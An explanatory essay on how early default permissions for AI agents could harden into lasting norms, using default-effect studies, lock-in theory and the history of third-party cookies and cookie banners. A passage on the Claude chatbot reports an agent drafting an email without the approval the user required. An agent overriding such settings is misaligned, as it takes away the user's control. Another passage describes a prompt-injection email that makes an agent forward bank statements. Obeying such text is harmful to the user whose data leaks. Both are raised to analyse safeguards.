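# How early default permissions for AI agents could harden into long-run norms

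## What a default permission is and how an early choice becomes fixed

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can take actions through software tools, such as sending mail or running commands, as well as produce text. It needs permission to open a mailbox, change a folder or charge a card. Few users set these permissions themselves. They accept the default, which is the setting that applies when the user or administrator chooses nothing. Agents are new, and their makers still change the defaults often. In other software, some early settings have lasted for decades, while companies have reversed others in a single update. Whether an early default for agents lasts depends partly on how it becomes established.

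A user might ask an agent to find last month's invoice from a plumber and forward it to an accountant. The agent needs to search the mailbox, read one message and its attachment, and send one message to one address. The grant that the user approves is usually far broader, typically covering reading all mail and sending to anyone, and it stays in force after the invoice has been sent. The set of data and actions that a grant covers is its permission scope, and giving software more access than its task needs is over-granting. Some excess read access is hard to avoid here, because the agent has to search widely when nobody knows in advance which message holds the invoice. The excess sending access is avoidable, because the user named the accountant at the start.

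Several parties set limits on what the agent can do, and the user is only one of them.

| Who sets the limit | What that party decides in the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Model maker | Which requests the model refuses, whatever the user's settings |
| App maker | Which tools the agent has, and whether it asks before sending |
| Operating system | Which folders the app can open, if the invoice is on the user's disk |
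| Outside service (here the mail provider) | Which scopes exist at all, such as "read all mail" |
| Employer | Whether staff may connect an agent to work mail |
| User | Which of the grants on offer to approve, refuse or withdraw |

The order of these decisions matters because the provider's choices limit the user's. Apps usually access a mailbox through OAuth, the common standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password. The email provider decides which permissions, called scopes, an app can request, so a user cannot grant access to only the plumber's messages unless the provider offers that option.

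Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish product-level permissions, which a company applies to everyone who uses its agent, from user-level permissions, which each person can set. Their example is a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule doesn't suit a traveller who books through a specialist agency or one who never wants their passport shared. In May and June 2026, they examined five commercial agents and found limits at several layers. ChatGPT refused to send an email worded like a common attack, citing OpenAI's safety checks, which no user had chosen. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, older sessions kept any folder access the user had granted. The researchers found no way to revoke it permanently except by using operating-system controls or removing the app.

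### Access and autonomy

An agent's access is what it can reach, and its autonomy is what it may do without asking. An agent that can read a whole mailbox but must ask before sending each message has wide access and little autonomy. An agent that can reach only a folder of invoices but may forward them freely has narrow access and a lot of autonomy.

The two settings guard against different failures. Suppose a message contains hidden text instructing the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that can open only invoices cannot send the statements because it has no access to them. If the agent can open the whole mailbox, the remaining safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action and helps only if the user reads it.

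Companies can set one without the other, and the same company can set them differently in two products. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy. In its agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to define a policy, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The label on a setting can also mislead. In the Claude chatbot, they selected "Needs approval" and asked for help with an email. Claude created the draft without asking for approval, and in the browser's log the request was tagged as not requiring it. A model had evidently decided for the user, a practice known as automated review, which the user could avoid only by blocking the tool or revoking access to it. All five products are closed and change quickly, so these observations describe them only as of early summer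 2026. They are still a good reason to judge a default by what the agent does under it more than by its name in the menu.

### Why people keep the setting they are given

The default effect is people's tendency to stay with the option that applies if they do nothing. In its best-known demonstration, in 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group read that they had moved to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, another read that residents were donors unless they declined, and a third had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one click. In the opt-in group, 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent in the group with no default.

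The contrast between whole countries was starker. About 12 percent of Germans had consented under an opt-in law, compared with 99.98 percent of Austrians, whose law presumed consent. The Dutch government sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, in a country of 15.8 million, and the consent rate did not change. Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations. People may read the default as a recommendation. Changing it takes effort and can require unpleasant thought. People also give more weight to what they would lose from a change than to what they would gain.

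A default can change recorded choices much more than the outcomes that depend on them, though, and consent is only one step towards a transplant. In the same researchers' statistical comparison of countries, donations rose from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people when donation was the default. That gain of about 16 percent is a small fraction of the gap in consent. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, likewise treats the default as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital systems that recover and transplant organs.

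*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants, to estimate the average effect of defaults. Each dataset compared an opt-in condition with an opt-out condition. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, that meant a difference of about 27 percentage points.

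The results varied widely around the average. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two were in the opposite direction. By the usual measure, 98 percent of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than sampling chance. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people saw the preset option as advice or as something they already had.

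Published averages are also too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues plotted each effect against its precision, since a lopsided plot suggests missing results. Their correction added eight supposedly missing studies and raised the average to 0.80, which would mean that the missing studies had found large effects. They found no significant lopsidedness in a second test, but advise caution because that test is unreliable when results vary so widely. Critics have since argued that selective publication inflates the average effects reported for "nudges", the wider family of techniques that includes defaults. The 2019 tests are too weak to settle that argument for defaults. The direction of the effect looks secure, but the figure of 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular screen.

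The strength of a default depends partly on how long people have to decide. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, varied that time in four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. The default had a clear advantage when time was short, but according to the abstract, that advantage was "trivial or nonexistent" when people had longer. A permission screen tends to appear when the user is in the middle of something else, which is close to the hurried condition. The user also has some reason to read the preset option as the maker's advice. Defaults therefore seem likely to be strong for agent permissions, though this is an inference, because the search for the 2019 pooled analysis ended in May 2017, before any such agents existed.

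### Defaults that slip

The legal scholar Lauren Willis disputes the lesson policymakers drew from such findings, that most people will stay in a default if it is set well. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) calls a default sticky if more people stay in it than would choose it if it were not the default, and slippery if it fails to hold people or holds fewer than its designers intended. Retirement saving is the standard example of a successful default. In one study of employers that enrolled new staff automatically, over 85 percent took part, nearly double the earlier rate. Employers, pension providers and most employees wanted that result.

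Bank overdrafts went differently. Until 2010 most American banks let customers overdraw with a debit card or at a cash machine and charged a fee each time. The median fee was $27 and the median debit overdraft about $20, so a customer who repaid in a week was borrowing at an annual rate above 7,000 percent. In 2010 a federal rule changed the default so that banks could charge a fee on these transactions only if the customer had opted in to overdraft coverage. The rule required a standard notice and forbade banks to give worse account terms to customers who declined.

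Banks that wanted the fee revenue worked to get customers' agreement. At the large banks that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied, 15 percent of all accounts had left the default by the end of 2010. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the figure was 45 percent overall and 66 percent at the banks with the highest rates. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of new accounts. The default held for most existing accounts, many of which belonged to people who never overdrew, but it held less well among the people regulators had written it for. Over 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the past year told pollsters they would rather have the card declined than pay a $35 fee.

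Willis concludes that a default set by policy will not stick when firms have a motive to oppose it and can reach the consumer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty usually make defaults stronger, but firms that oppose a default can exploit them to move people away from it. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory: when understanding the options takes effort, some people leave a default without knowing what they are giving up.

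Defaults that firms choose themselves work differently. When telephone companies sold a wire-maintenance plan as an extra, 44 percent of customers took it. When the companies included the plan unless customers removed it, over 80 percent kept it. Willis also cites an experiment in which the default had little or no effect once the experimenters removed the effort of changing it, the time spent in the default position and any hint of advice. People stay because of both the default and the process for leaving it, and a firm that controls both can make leaving harder or easier.

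The makers of agents control both. They choose most of the starting settings, design the screen where users change them, and have daily contact with users. A wide grant that makes the product more useful or more profitable should therefore be sticky. A narrow grant that a regulator imposes against the maker's interest would meet all four of Willis's conditions. Even without pressure from a firm, users can tire of a cautious default. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent approval prompts cause privacy fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

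### From a habit to lock-in

User inertia alone doesn't explain why a whole industry would keep a setting for decades, because the company that controls the setting could change it and inertia would then keep users on the new one. Economists explain this longer persistence as lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become difficult or expensive, even if a better option exists.

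The classic case is the typewriter keyboard. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys over several years to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs already avoided the jamming. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers built it around Remington's keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters that had no typebars to jam began to offer QWERTY too.

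David attributed this to three features of the wider system. Typists' skills had to match the machines' layout, so each was worth more where the other was plentiful (technical interrelatedness). The system became cheaper for everyone as more people joined it (economies of scale). And retraining a typist on another layout was expensive (quasi-irreversibility of investment). Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little expense, and less each year, while the stock of trained typists grew, so they adapted their machines to the layout typists already knew.

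The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the process a mathematical form, first in a working paper, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in a journal article of 1989. Two options, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an overview for economic historians, sets out the 1989 version with numbers. For an adopter who prefers A:

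- value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (existing users of A)
- value of B = 8 + 0.1 × (existing users of B)

This adopter abandons A when 8 + 0.1 × B's users exceeds 10 + 0.1 × A's users. That happens when 0.1 × B's lead exceeds 2, so B must lead by more than 20 users.

| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice of an adopter who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 14 | 13 | A |
| 40 | 60 | 14 | 14 | Either |
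| 40 | 61 | 14 | 14.1 | B |
| 40 | 161 | 14 | 24.1 | B |

Likewise, adopters who prefer B switch to A once it leads by more than 20. While the lead stays within those limits, everyone follows personal taste and the lead drifts at random. Once it crosses a limit, every later arrival makes the same choice and the gap only grows. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical note, treats the process as a random walk between two barriers that it cannot recross. If the options start level, each has an even chance of taking the whole market, and the lead takes roughly 400 arrivals on average to reach a barrier. An option that happens to get 10 users ahead has about three chances in four of doing so.

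The table also shows that intervening later takes a much larger subsidy. When B has 61 users, a subsidy to A of slightly more than 0.1 is enough to win over the next adopter who prefers A. A hundred users later, it takes more than 10. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded option and that large ones risk driving out the other option.

So far neither option is better overall, because tastes differ. In Arthur's variation, everyone has the same tastes, and the option that would be better in the long run can still lose. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 per user of A, and B at 4 plus 0.3 per user of B. B would be worth more than A if each had more than 30 users. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A, the second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and nobody ever starts B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next adopter, while B would have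 been worth 31 if the first 90 had chosen it. A narrow, task-by-task permission for agents might resemble B, because it is clumsy while few mail services and apps support it and convenient once most do. The adopters would mainly be developers, who save work by building on whatever scheme everyone else already supports.

The model gets its clarity from strong assumptions, which Arthur states openly. Adopters choose once and keep what they chose. They look only at past adoptions and form no expectations about later ones. Nobody owns or promotes either option. Agent permissions fit the first and last assumptions poorly, because companies own the software and can change it remotely after people have adopted it.

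### The objection that persistence proves nothing

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the keyboard story and then the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to its main rival, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak recovered its cost within ten days. By Puffert's account, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. If the Navy's figure were right, employers had passed up an easy profit for forty years, which ought to have raised doubts about the figure. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay went further and argued that each layout in the QWERTY family was a highly efficient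 adaptation to its users' needs.

Liebowitz and Margolis raised the theoretical objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995). They distinguished three kinds of persistence: one that does no harm, one that people regret but could not have foreseen or could not cheaply undo, and one in which an error persists even though somebody could have profited by correcting it. Only the third would be a market failure, and they thought it required implausible assumptions. In Arthur's second example, the owner of B could sell below cost until 30 people had joined and recover the money later. If nobody finds this worth doing, perhaps the switch costs more than it would bring, and the "inferior" option is the best available once those costs are counted.

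Puffert replies that the owner of B would need to know the later payoffs, which nobody knows when a technology is new, so a market can settle before anyone learns what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis also left David's actual mechanism, the typing schools that taught only QWERTY, largely unanswered. They suggested that manufacturers could have offered their own training, but gave no evidence that any did. Puffert adds that lock-in determines who gains as well as the total gain, and that judging only overall efficiency misses this. This matters for permissions because one party may benefit from wide access while another bears the risk.

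The critics have the better evidence on QWERTY, so it is a weak example of an early choice locking in a bad outcome. The mechanism doesn't depend on this example, but anyone who claims that a default has had this effect has to show that a better alternative existed and what adopting it would have required, not just that the default is old.

### What hardens, and how to tell

Technical dependence, revenue dependence, user habit and legal form can each make a default permission hard to change. They differ in who would bear the burden of undoing them.

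Technical dependence is an instance of David's interrelatedness. Once developers have written invoice tools, calendar assistants and backup services that expect to read a whole mailbox, a provider that narrows that access breaks them. The disruption to developers and users grows with every new tool.

Revenue dependence arises when somebody earns money from the setting and will therefore resist changing it, even if the change is technically trivial. Overdraft fees made up about three-quarters of the service charges that American banks collected on deposit accounts in 2006, which explains why some banks worked to undo the 2010 default.

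User habit covers skills and expectations. Examples include the typist's trained fingers and a person's learned tendency to approve every request without reading it. Habit is the easiest of the four to misjudge because it can look like preference. A company may also be able to redirect it overnight by changing what happens when the user does nothing.

Legal form is the least obvious way an early choice becomes fixed. A statute, regulation or contract can fix a practice by describing it, for example by requiring a notice or a consent form with set wording. Firms then build their systems to satisfy the description, which stays in force after the technology changes. The overdraft rule is a small example of this hazard. Willis describes how firms subject to such a rule can follow its wording while defeating its aim.

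The test for lock-in has to be strict enough to satisfy Liebowitz and Margolis. A default is locked in only if switching costs keep it in place when a better option is available. An option is available if somebody has built it and it works. It is better if it leaves the people whose data and accounts are at stake better off, after allowing for any lost convenience. Switching costs include the revenue a firm would give up, since the firm bears that cost when it decides, even if someone else gains.

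Suppose that in ten years agents still get access to a user's whole mailbox to find one invoice. If agents with narrower access kept missing the invoice, broad access lasted because it worked better. If narrower access worked well but users never opened the settings page, the default effect is enough to explain the practice, and the provider could end it with an update. It would be lock-in if narrower access worked and left users better off, but the provider still kept the broad default because changing it would break thousands of existing tools or cut off an important source of income.

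## Third-party cookies and the standard that browsers did not follow

A third-party cookie is a small identifier stored in the browser by a site other than the one the user is visiting, often to track people from site to site. Netscape's browser accepted these cookies by default in 1994, and in 2025 Google decided that Chrome would continue to accept them. But under the official internet standard for cookies from 1997 to 2011, browsers were supposed to refuse them unless the user chose otherwise. Cookies are a better test of lock-in than the QWERTY keyboard because a written standard set out a different default almost from the start.

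### How an advertiser follows a browser

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has no memory. A server treats each request as if it came from a new visitor, so a shop that relied on HTTP alone would lose the customer's basket at every click. A cookie fills the gap:

1. The browser asks the shop's server for a page.
2. The server returns the page with an extra line, the Set-Cookie header, which holds a short text such as "id=7f3a".
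3. The browser stores the text and sends it back with every later request to that server, until the cookie expires.

The text in a cookie is usually an arbitrary identifier that the server uses to look up a record, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Other ways of recognizing a user worked badly. Everyone in an office may share one internet address, and an identifier in the page's web address can take the user back to an older basket when they press the Back button.

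Most pages also contain content from other companies' servers, which the browser fetches without asking the user. Suppose an advertising company at ads.example supplies banners to a newspaper, a health site and a shoe shop.

| Page the user opens | What the browser sends to ads.example | What ads.example can record |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article on knee surgery | Request for the banner, address of the article | New browser, labelled 7f3a, read about knee surgery |
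| Health site's page on painkillers | Request, page address, 7f3a | 7f3a read about painkillers |
| Shoe shop's running shoes | Request, page address, 7f3a | 7f3a looked at running shoes |

The advertiser can connect the visits because all three banner requests go to its server, and the browser returns the same cookie each time. The newspaper's own cookies never reach the health site. The user has never knowingly visited ads.example. The advertiser's record of the visits has no name until one of the sites supplies it, for instance from an order form.

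A shopping basket only needs an identifier that works on one site. Browsers over-granted on a large scale by also accepting cookies from every embedded server, which gave advertisers an identifier that worked wherever their banners appeared.

### A rule older than most of the industry it threatened

Netscape added cookies at a customer's request and shipped them in the first public version of its Navigator browser in September 1994. Few people knew they were there. In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a small group to agree on one mechanism. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, and Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's specification, was a member.

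Kristol had proposed a simpler design of his own. The group soon set it aside because Netscape's cookies, though only about fifteen months old, were already in wide use, and a new mechanism would have had to wait for both browsers and servers to adopt it.

The group identified the problem with third-party cookies in February 1996. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, realized that a company with content on many sites could use cookies to build profiles of their visitors, and he persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. He inferred the profiling risk from how cookies were designed, because the group was barely aware of advertising networks. DoubleClick, which became one of the best-known networks, had incorporated only that January, and no one mentioned it in the group's discussions until June.

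The standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), appeared in February 1997 as RFC 2109. It distinguished requests that a user can check beforehand, such as following a link whose address appears when the user points at it, from requests that the browser makes by itself, such as loading a banner. When the browser made a request by itself, it had to refuse cookies from unrelated sites. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted this ban, but it had to be off by default.

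The draft was essentially complete by July 1996, but the IETF took another seven months to review and publish it. Between the group's first meeting and publication, advertising networks became common on the web, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer grew from a marginal product into a serious rival to Navigator. The rule would have disturbed almost nobody when Holtman proposed it, but by the time it was published it threatened companies that had customers and revenue.

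### Why advertisers fought over a setting anyone could change

In August 1996 Paul Grand told the IETF that the rule would hurt web commerce by stopping sites from using outside firms for advertising and other services. An IETF official replied that such firms could still operate without tracking users. The protests grew after publication. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued in March 1997 that turning these cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because 99 percent of people would see no reason to change the setting. He conceded that privacy was an important issue. The working group's mailing list carried 69 messages on the subject in a week.

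Kristol agreed with Merriman that the average person would leave the settings alone, and he thought this was why advertisers objected to the default. But he disagreed about how much damage the default would do. A browser without third-party cookies can still receive advertisements, though the advertising network can no longer choose them using a person's history across many sites. Kristol thought the rule threatened the business model based on that tracking, but not advertising itself.

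A figure from 2001 seems to support Merriman. WebSideStory, a web-analytics firm, reported that users had rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies in over a billion page views. This shows that few people departed from the browser's setting, but it is weak evidence that they approved of it. The count included all cookies, even those that shops needed to keep track of a basket, so anyone who blocked everything lost much of the web. Browsers could warn before accepting each cookie, but on some sites the warnings were so frequent that the site became almost unusable. Kristol also thought that many people did not know that cookies existed or that companies could use them for tracking.

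Some critics accepted the privacy concern but doubted that a rule about cookies would help. During the 1996 review of the draft, Benjamin Franz argued that sites denied an open way of sharing cookies would turn to covert ones, leaving users with a false sense of security. In the later dispute over the default, Holtman argued that the standard removed one behaviour that users did not expect and was not presented as a way to raise privacy across the web. Franz's objection does not undermine that modest aim, but the aim's modesty also means that blocking cookies was never going to end tracking.

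### What the browser makers did

Netscape told the US Federal Trade Commission in 1997 that future versions of its browser would improve cookie technology. It added a control that let users refuse third-party cookies, but left those cookies on by default. Microsoft released patches with more extensive controls for Internet Explorer and then backed away from them. Kristol recalled that one critic, an employee of a major vendor, told him the company would never support the standard.

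Kristol thought the companies had commercial reasons for not following the standard. Both gave their browsers away while competing for market share, so the users who would have gained from a stricter default paid them nothing. Their paying customers were website operators, who bought their server software and wanted targeted advertising.

The standard also had a technical fault unrelated to privacy. RFC 2109 added new fields to Netscape's Set-Cookie header, on the assumption that older browsers would ignore them. Navigator did, because it took the first name and value in the header as the cookie. Internet Explorer took the last pair it did not recognise, so it stored and returned the wrong text. To fix this, the group created a second header, Set-Cookie2. Sites would have had to send both headers for years with little benefit, and browser makers had little reason to support a header that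 few sites sent.

This is the interrelatedness that David described in typewriters and typists, and it explains much of why the new format failed. It can't explain why browsers accepted third-party cookies by default, because a browser could refuse them in Netscape's original format without any website changing its software, as Netscape's own optional control did.

The IETF kept the rule when it replaced the standard in October 2000 with RFC 2965, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 2000). It also made the wording firmer, under which browsers "MUST disable all cookie processing" for requests to third parties that the user could not check, again with an optional override that was off by default. The effort had taken five and a half years, and the major vendors largely ignored the result. The IETF could approve a standard without their consent, because it works by rough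 consensus among whoever takes part, but it had no power to make anyone adopt one.

In April 2011, RFC 6265 dropped the rule, which had been in the standard for fourteen years. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, called third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" but gave browsers "wide latitude to experiment" and endorsed no policy. He was cautious because two cooperating servers can often track a person without any cookie by putting an identifier in web addresses, a reason similar to Franz's.

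### Two browsers changed the default

Some browser makers used that latitude to restrict third-party cookies by default. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers in 2019, and in 2022 it began keeping the remaining third-party cookies in a separate store for each site. As a result, ads.example gets one identifier at the newspaper and an unrelated one at the shoe shop, and cannot match them. Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since 2020. Users of both browsers got the new setting through an update and did not have to change it themselves.

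The standard has begun to follow browser practice. The IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a draft replacement for RFC 6265, notes that most browsers now limit third-party cookies in some way. It recommends a policy "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit", but does not require any particular method and describes the browsers' changes as experiments. Two editors from Google and one from Apple were still working on the draft in November 2026 (Bingler, West and Wilander, *Cookies*, 2026). They aim to record how sites and browsers already use cookies, and to add no new syntax or meaning.

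Safari and Firefox changed the old default, although their users had the same habits as everyone else and visited websites that ran the same software. So neither the habits nor the software made the default impossible to change.

### Chrome's long retreat

Google announced in January 2020 that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. It postponed the date three times, eventually to 2025. Meanwhile, it built the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to replace some functions of the cookies with less tracking. Topics let advertisers see the broad interests that Chrome inferred from a person's browsing. Protected Audience ran advertising auctions on the user's device, so a shop could advertise to past visitors without a shared identifier. Attribution Reporting measured whether an advertisement had led to a purchase.

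The plan drew an investigation from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which suspected an abuse of a dominant position. Publishers and advertising firms that compete with Google rely on third-party cookies to recognise the same person on different sites. In the decision that closed the case, the CMA (2025) set out its original concerns:

- Google could restrict tracking for its rivals while keeping the same ability for itself.
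- It could favour its own advertising business by moving important functions into Chrome, where outsiders could not inspect them.
- It could deny Chrome users a real choice about how advertisers used their data.

In February 2022, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted legally binding commitments from Google. They set conditions on how Google could remove third-party cookies but did not require it to keep them. Google had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the replacements, and avoid discriminating against competitors. Once the cookies were gone, it would also have to limit its use of data in its own advertising business.

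In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed a prompt asking every user whether to keep or restrict them. The CMA said its concerns remained and began to consider changes to Google's commitments. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt too, leaving the existing controls in the settings menu. The following month it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen organisations that replied to the CMA's consultation opposed the release. Several warned that Google could change its mind again, and one said Google still had commercial reasons to remove the cookies.

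The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025. It reasoned that its concerns had arisen from Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, that Google no longer had such a plan, and that the possibility of Google reviving one did not justify continued monitoring. The CMA said it could open a new investigation if that happened. The same day, Google announced that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other Privacy Sandbox tools.

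### Google's interests and everyone else's costs

In the competition case, the CMA had worried that removing third-party cookies would help Google, because rivals would lose their main means of tracking while Google kept its own. If so, a purely self-interested Google should have removed them. This complicates the explanation that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, kept the cookies because it profits from them.

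But Google's interests were mixed. It also places ads on other companies' sites, and that business used third-party cookies, as its competitors did. The commitments then reduced what Google could gain from removing the cookies, because it would have had to treat rivals equally and restrict its own use of data. Removal would still have taken work and caused disruption. The regulator never told Google to keep the cookies, but it may have weakened Google's reasons for removing them. This is an inference from Google's incentives and doesn't establish what its managers considered.

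Replacing cookies would also have cost other companies money. The CMA concluded from tests that publishers would earn materially less with the Privacy Sandbox tools than they did from visitors with cookies. Fewer than 20 percent of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions by September 2025, but this evidence is ambiguous, because after April 2025 cookies were staying and sites had little reason to invest in a substitute. The revenue result is stronger evidence that Google's replacements did not work well enough for the businesses that would have had to depend on them.

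Safari and Firefox show that people can use the web when third-party cookies are blocked without a replacement. Blocking them this way is probably better for the person being tracked, even allowing for the workarounds that Barth described. But the experience of those browsers doesn't show that the same change in Chrome would have cost publishers little. Chrome is the most widely used browser, and while it accepted the cookies, publishers could still earn money from tracked visitors there. They would have lost that income too if Chrome had blocked the cookies.

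The default therefore seems to have persisted for different reasons at different times. In 1997 the web did not yet depend heavily on third-party cookies, and a browser maker could have refused them with a small change to its own software. Netscape and Microsoft kept them on because their paying customers wanted them. That is revenue dependence, but it is hard to call it lock-in. Their choice then applied to nearly everyone because few users changed the default.

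By 2020 a large advertising trade had grown around the setting. A working alternative existed, but moving Chrome to it would have cut the income of many publishers and advertising firms, including Google. That comes much closer to meeting the strict test for lock-in. It also fits Arthur's model, in which a small push is enough early on and a large one may fail later. But publishers' losses cannot be the whole explanation, because Apple went ahead even though it imposed some of those losses on them. Apple had far less advertising revenue at stake on other companies' sites than Google did, and no competition authority had made it negotiate the terms.

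Formal rules did little to harden the original default of accepting third-party cookies. For fourteen years the written standard called for the opposite, and browser makers ignored it without penalty. Law became important only when Google tried to abandon the default, and then it protected competitors that depended on the cookies. European privacy law left the browser setting alone and required websites to obtain consent, which led to the cookie banner.

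## Cookie banners and browser opt-out signals

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 required websites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 amendment required sites to get consent before storing anything on a visitor's device, unless the storage was strictly necessary for a service the visitor had asked for, such as a shopping basket. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, tightened the test by requiring consent to be a clear act that was freely given, specific and informed.

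European law therefore disallowed tracking unless the user agreed to it, but most browsers still allowed it by default. None of these laws required browser makers to change that default. The GDPR's general duty of data protection by default applies to companies that process personal data, not to those that only write the software. So each site that wanted to use advertising cookies had to ask for permission itself, on a screen of its own design.

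The share of popular European websites with a cookie banner rose from 46 percent in January 2018 to 62 percent after the GDPR took effect, according to counts cited in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019). The number of outside services built into European sites barely changed. Of the 1,000 banners from August 2018 that the researchers inspected, about 86 percent offered either no choice or only a button to agree, and 57 percent used design to steer people towards accepting, for example by highlighting that button.

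### The same question with the boxes ticked or empty

Between November 2018 and March 2019, the same team ran three experiments with cookie banners on a German shopping site, with 82,890 visitors in total. The site showed each new visitor one of several versions in rotation. In the second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, some banners had a checkbox for each type of cookie or each company. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30 percent of people on mobile devices and 10 percent on computers accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1 percent accepted everything, and between 1 and 4 percent allowed at least one item.

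Those figures count everyone who saw the banner, including the many who ignored it. Utz and colleagues also separately analyzed the people who either accepted or declined everything. They compared the result with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites.

| Boxes when the banner appeared | Accepted everything, German shop | Accepted everything, Cookiebot's sites |
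|---|---|---|
| Ticked | 83.6% of 1,380 people | 98.8% of 1,988,681 records |
| Empty | 0.2% of 1,239 people | 5.6% of 1,135,090 records |

The Cookiebot records come from 2,000 sites, so the pattern isn't limited to one shop. But the owners of those sites chose their own banners. Only the German experiment varied the banner on a single site, so it is better evidence that the ticks caused the difference.

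The experiment doesn't show that the empty-box result reflects what visitors wanted, either. When the banner had two equally prominent buttons, more people accepted cookies than declined them. Most visitors left the site within ten seconds. In the first experiment, 37.1 percent of visitors responded to a box at the lower left of the screen, but only 2.9 percent responded to a bar at the top.

A follow-up survey gives some idea of what people were thinking, though only 110 answered it. Of the 61 who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. Of 94 respondents, 28 expected to lose access to the site if they declined. A site's consent rate therefore depends mostly on the banner and is poor evidence of what visitors think about tracking.

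European law set a protective default, but the firms that wanted people to leave that default designed the screen where they made the choice. Willis found the same weakness in the overdraft rule.

### After the user says no

Pre-ticked boxes do not count as valid consent under the GDPR, but a site can make refusal difficult in other ways. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) covers 3,000 sites that an automated browser visited in May 2026 from the UK, which kept the EU's consent rules after Brexit. The browser loaded 2,061 of the sites, and 1,058 showed a banner. A third of the banners had no direct way to refuse, and another 17 percent made refusing less prominent than accepting.

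Accepting a cookie banner raised tracker activity about fivefold on average, but refusing does not reliably prevent tracking. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite a study of 97,000 European sites that compared the cookies each site used with the purposes it declared. Among sites with a refuse button, 65.4 percent still placed analytics or advertising cookies after the user pressed it.

Part of the reason is technical. A refusal on a cookie banner is a request that works only if every company receiving it complies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, describes how sites commonly contact advertising companies as usual, attach a note of the user's refusal, and rely on the recipients to discard the data. Safari's block on third-party cookies doesn't depend on those companies' cooperation, because the browser never stores or returns the cookie.

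Whether a refusal takes effect can also depend on settings the user never sees. In June 2026 Google removed a control in its Analytics service that let websites keep visitor data away from Google's advertising business. According to ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, the share of major European sites that kept tracking after a refusal then rose from 52 to 56 percent. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and the article relies heavily on the head of Privado, a privacy-software company with a commercial interest in the problem.

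### Do Not Track and the meaning of a default

Privacy advocates had already tried to put the choice in the browser. In 2009 Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that attached an extra line, the Do Not Track (DNT) header, to every request the browser sent. A value of 1 meant the user did not want to be tracked, and 0 meant the user allowed it. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission recommended a browser setting of this kind, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, began writing a specification for it.

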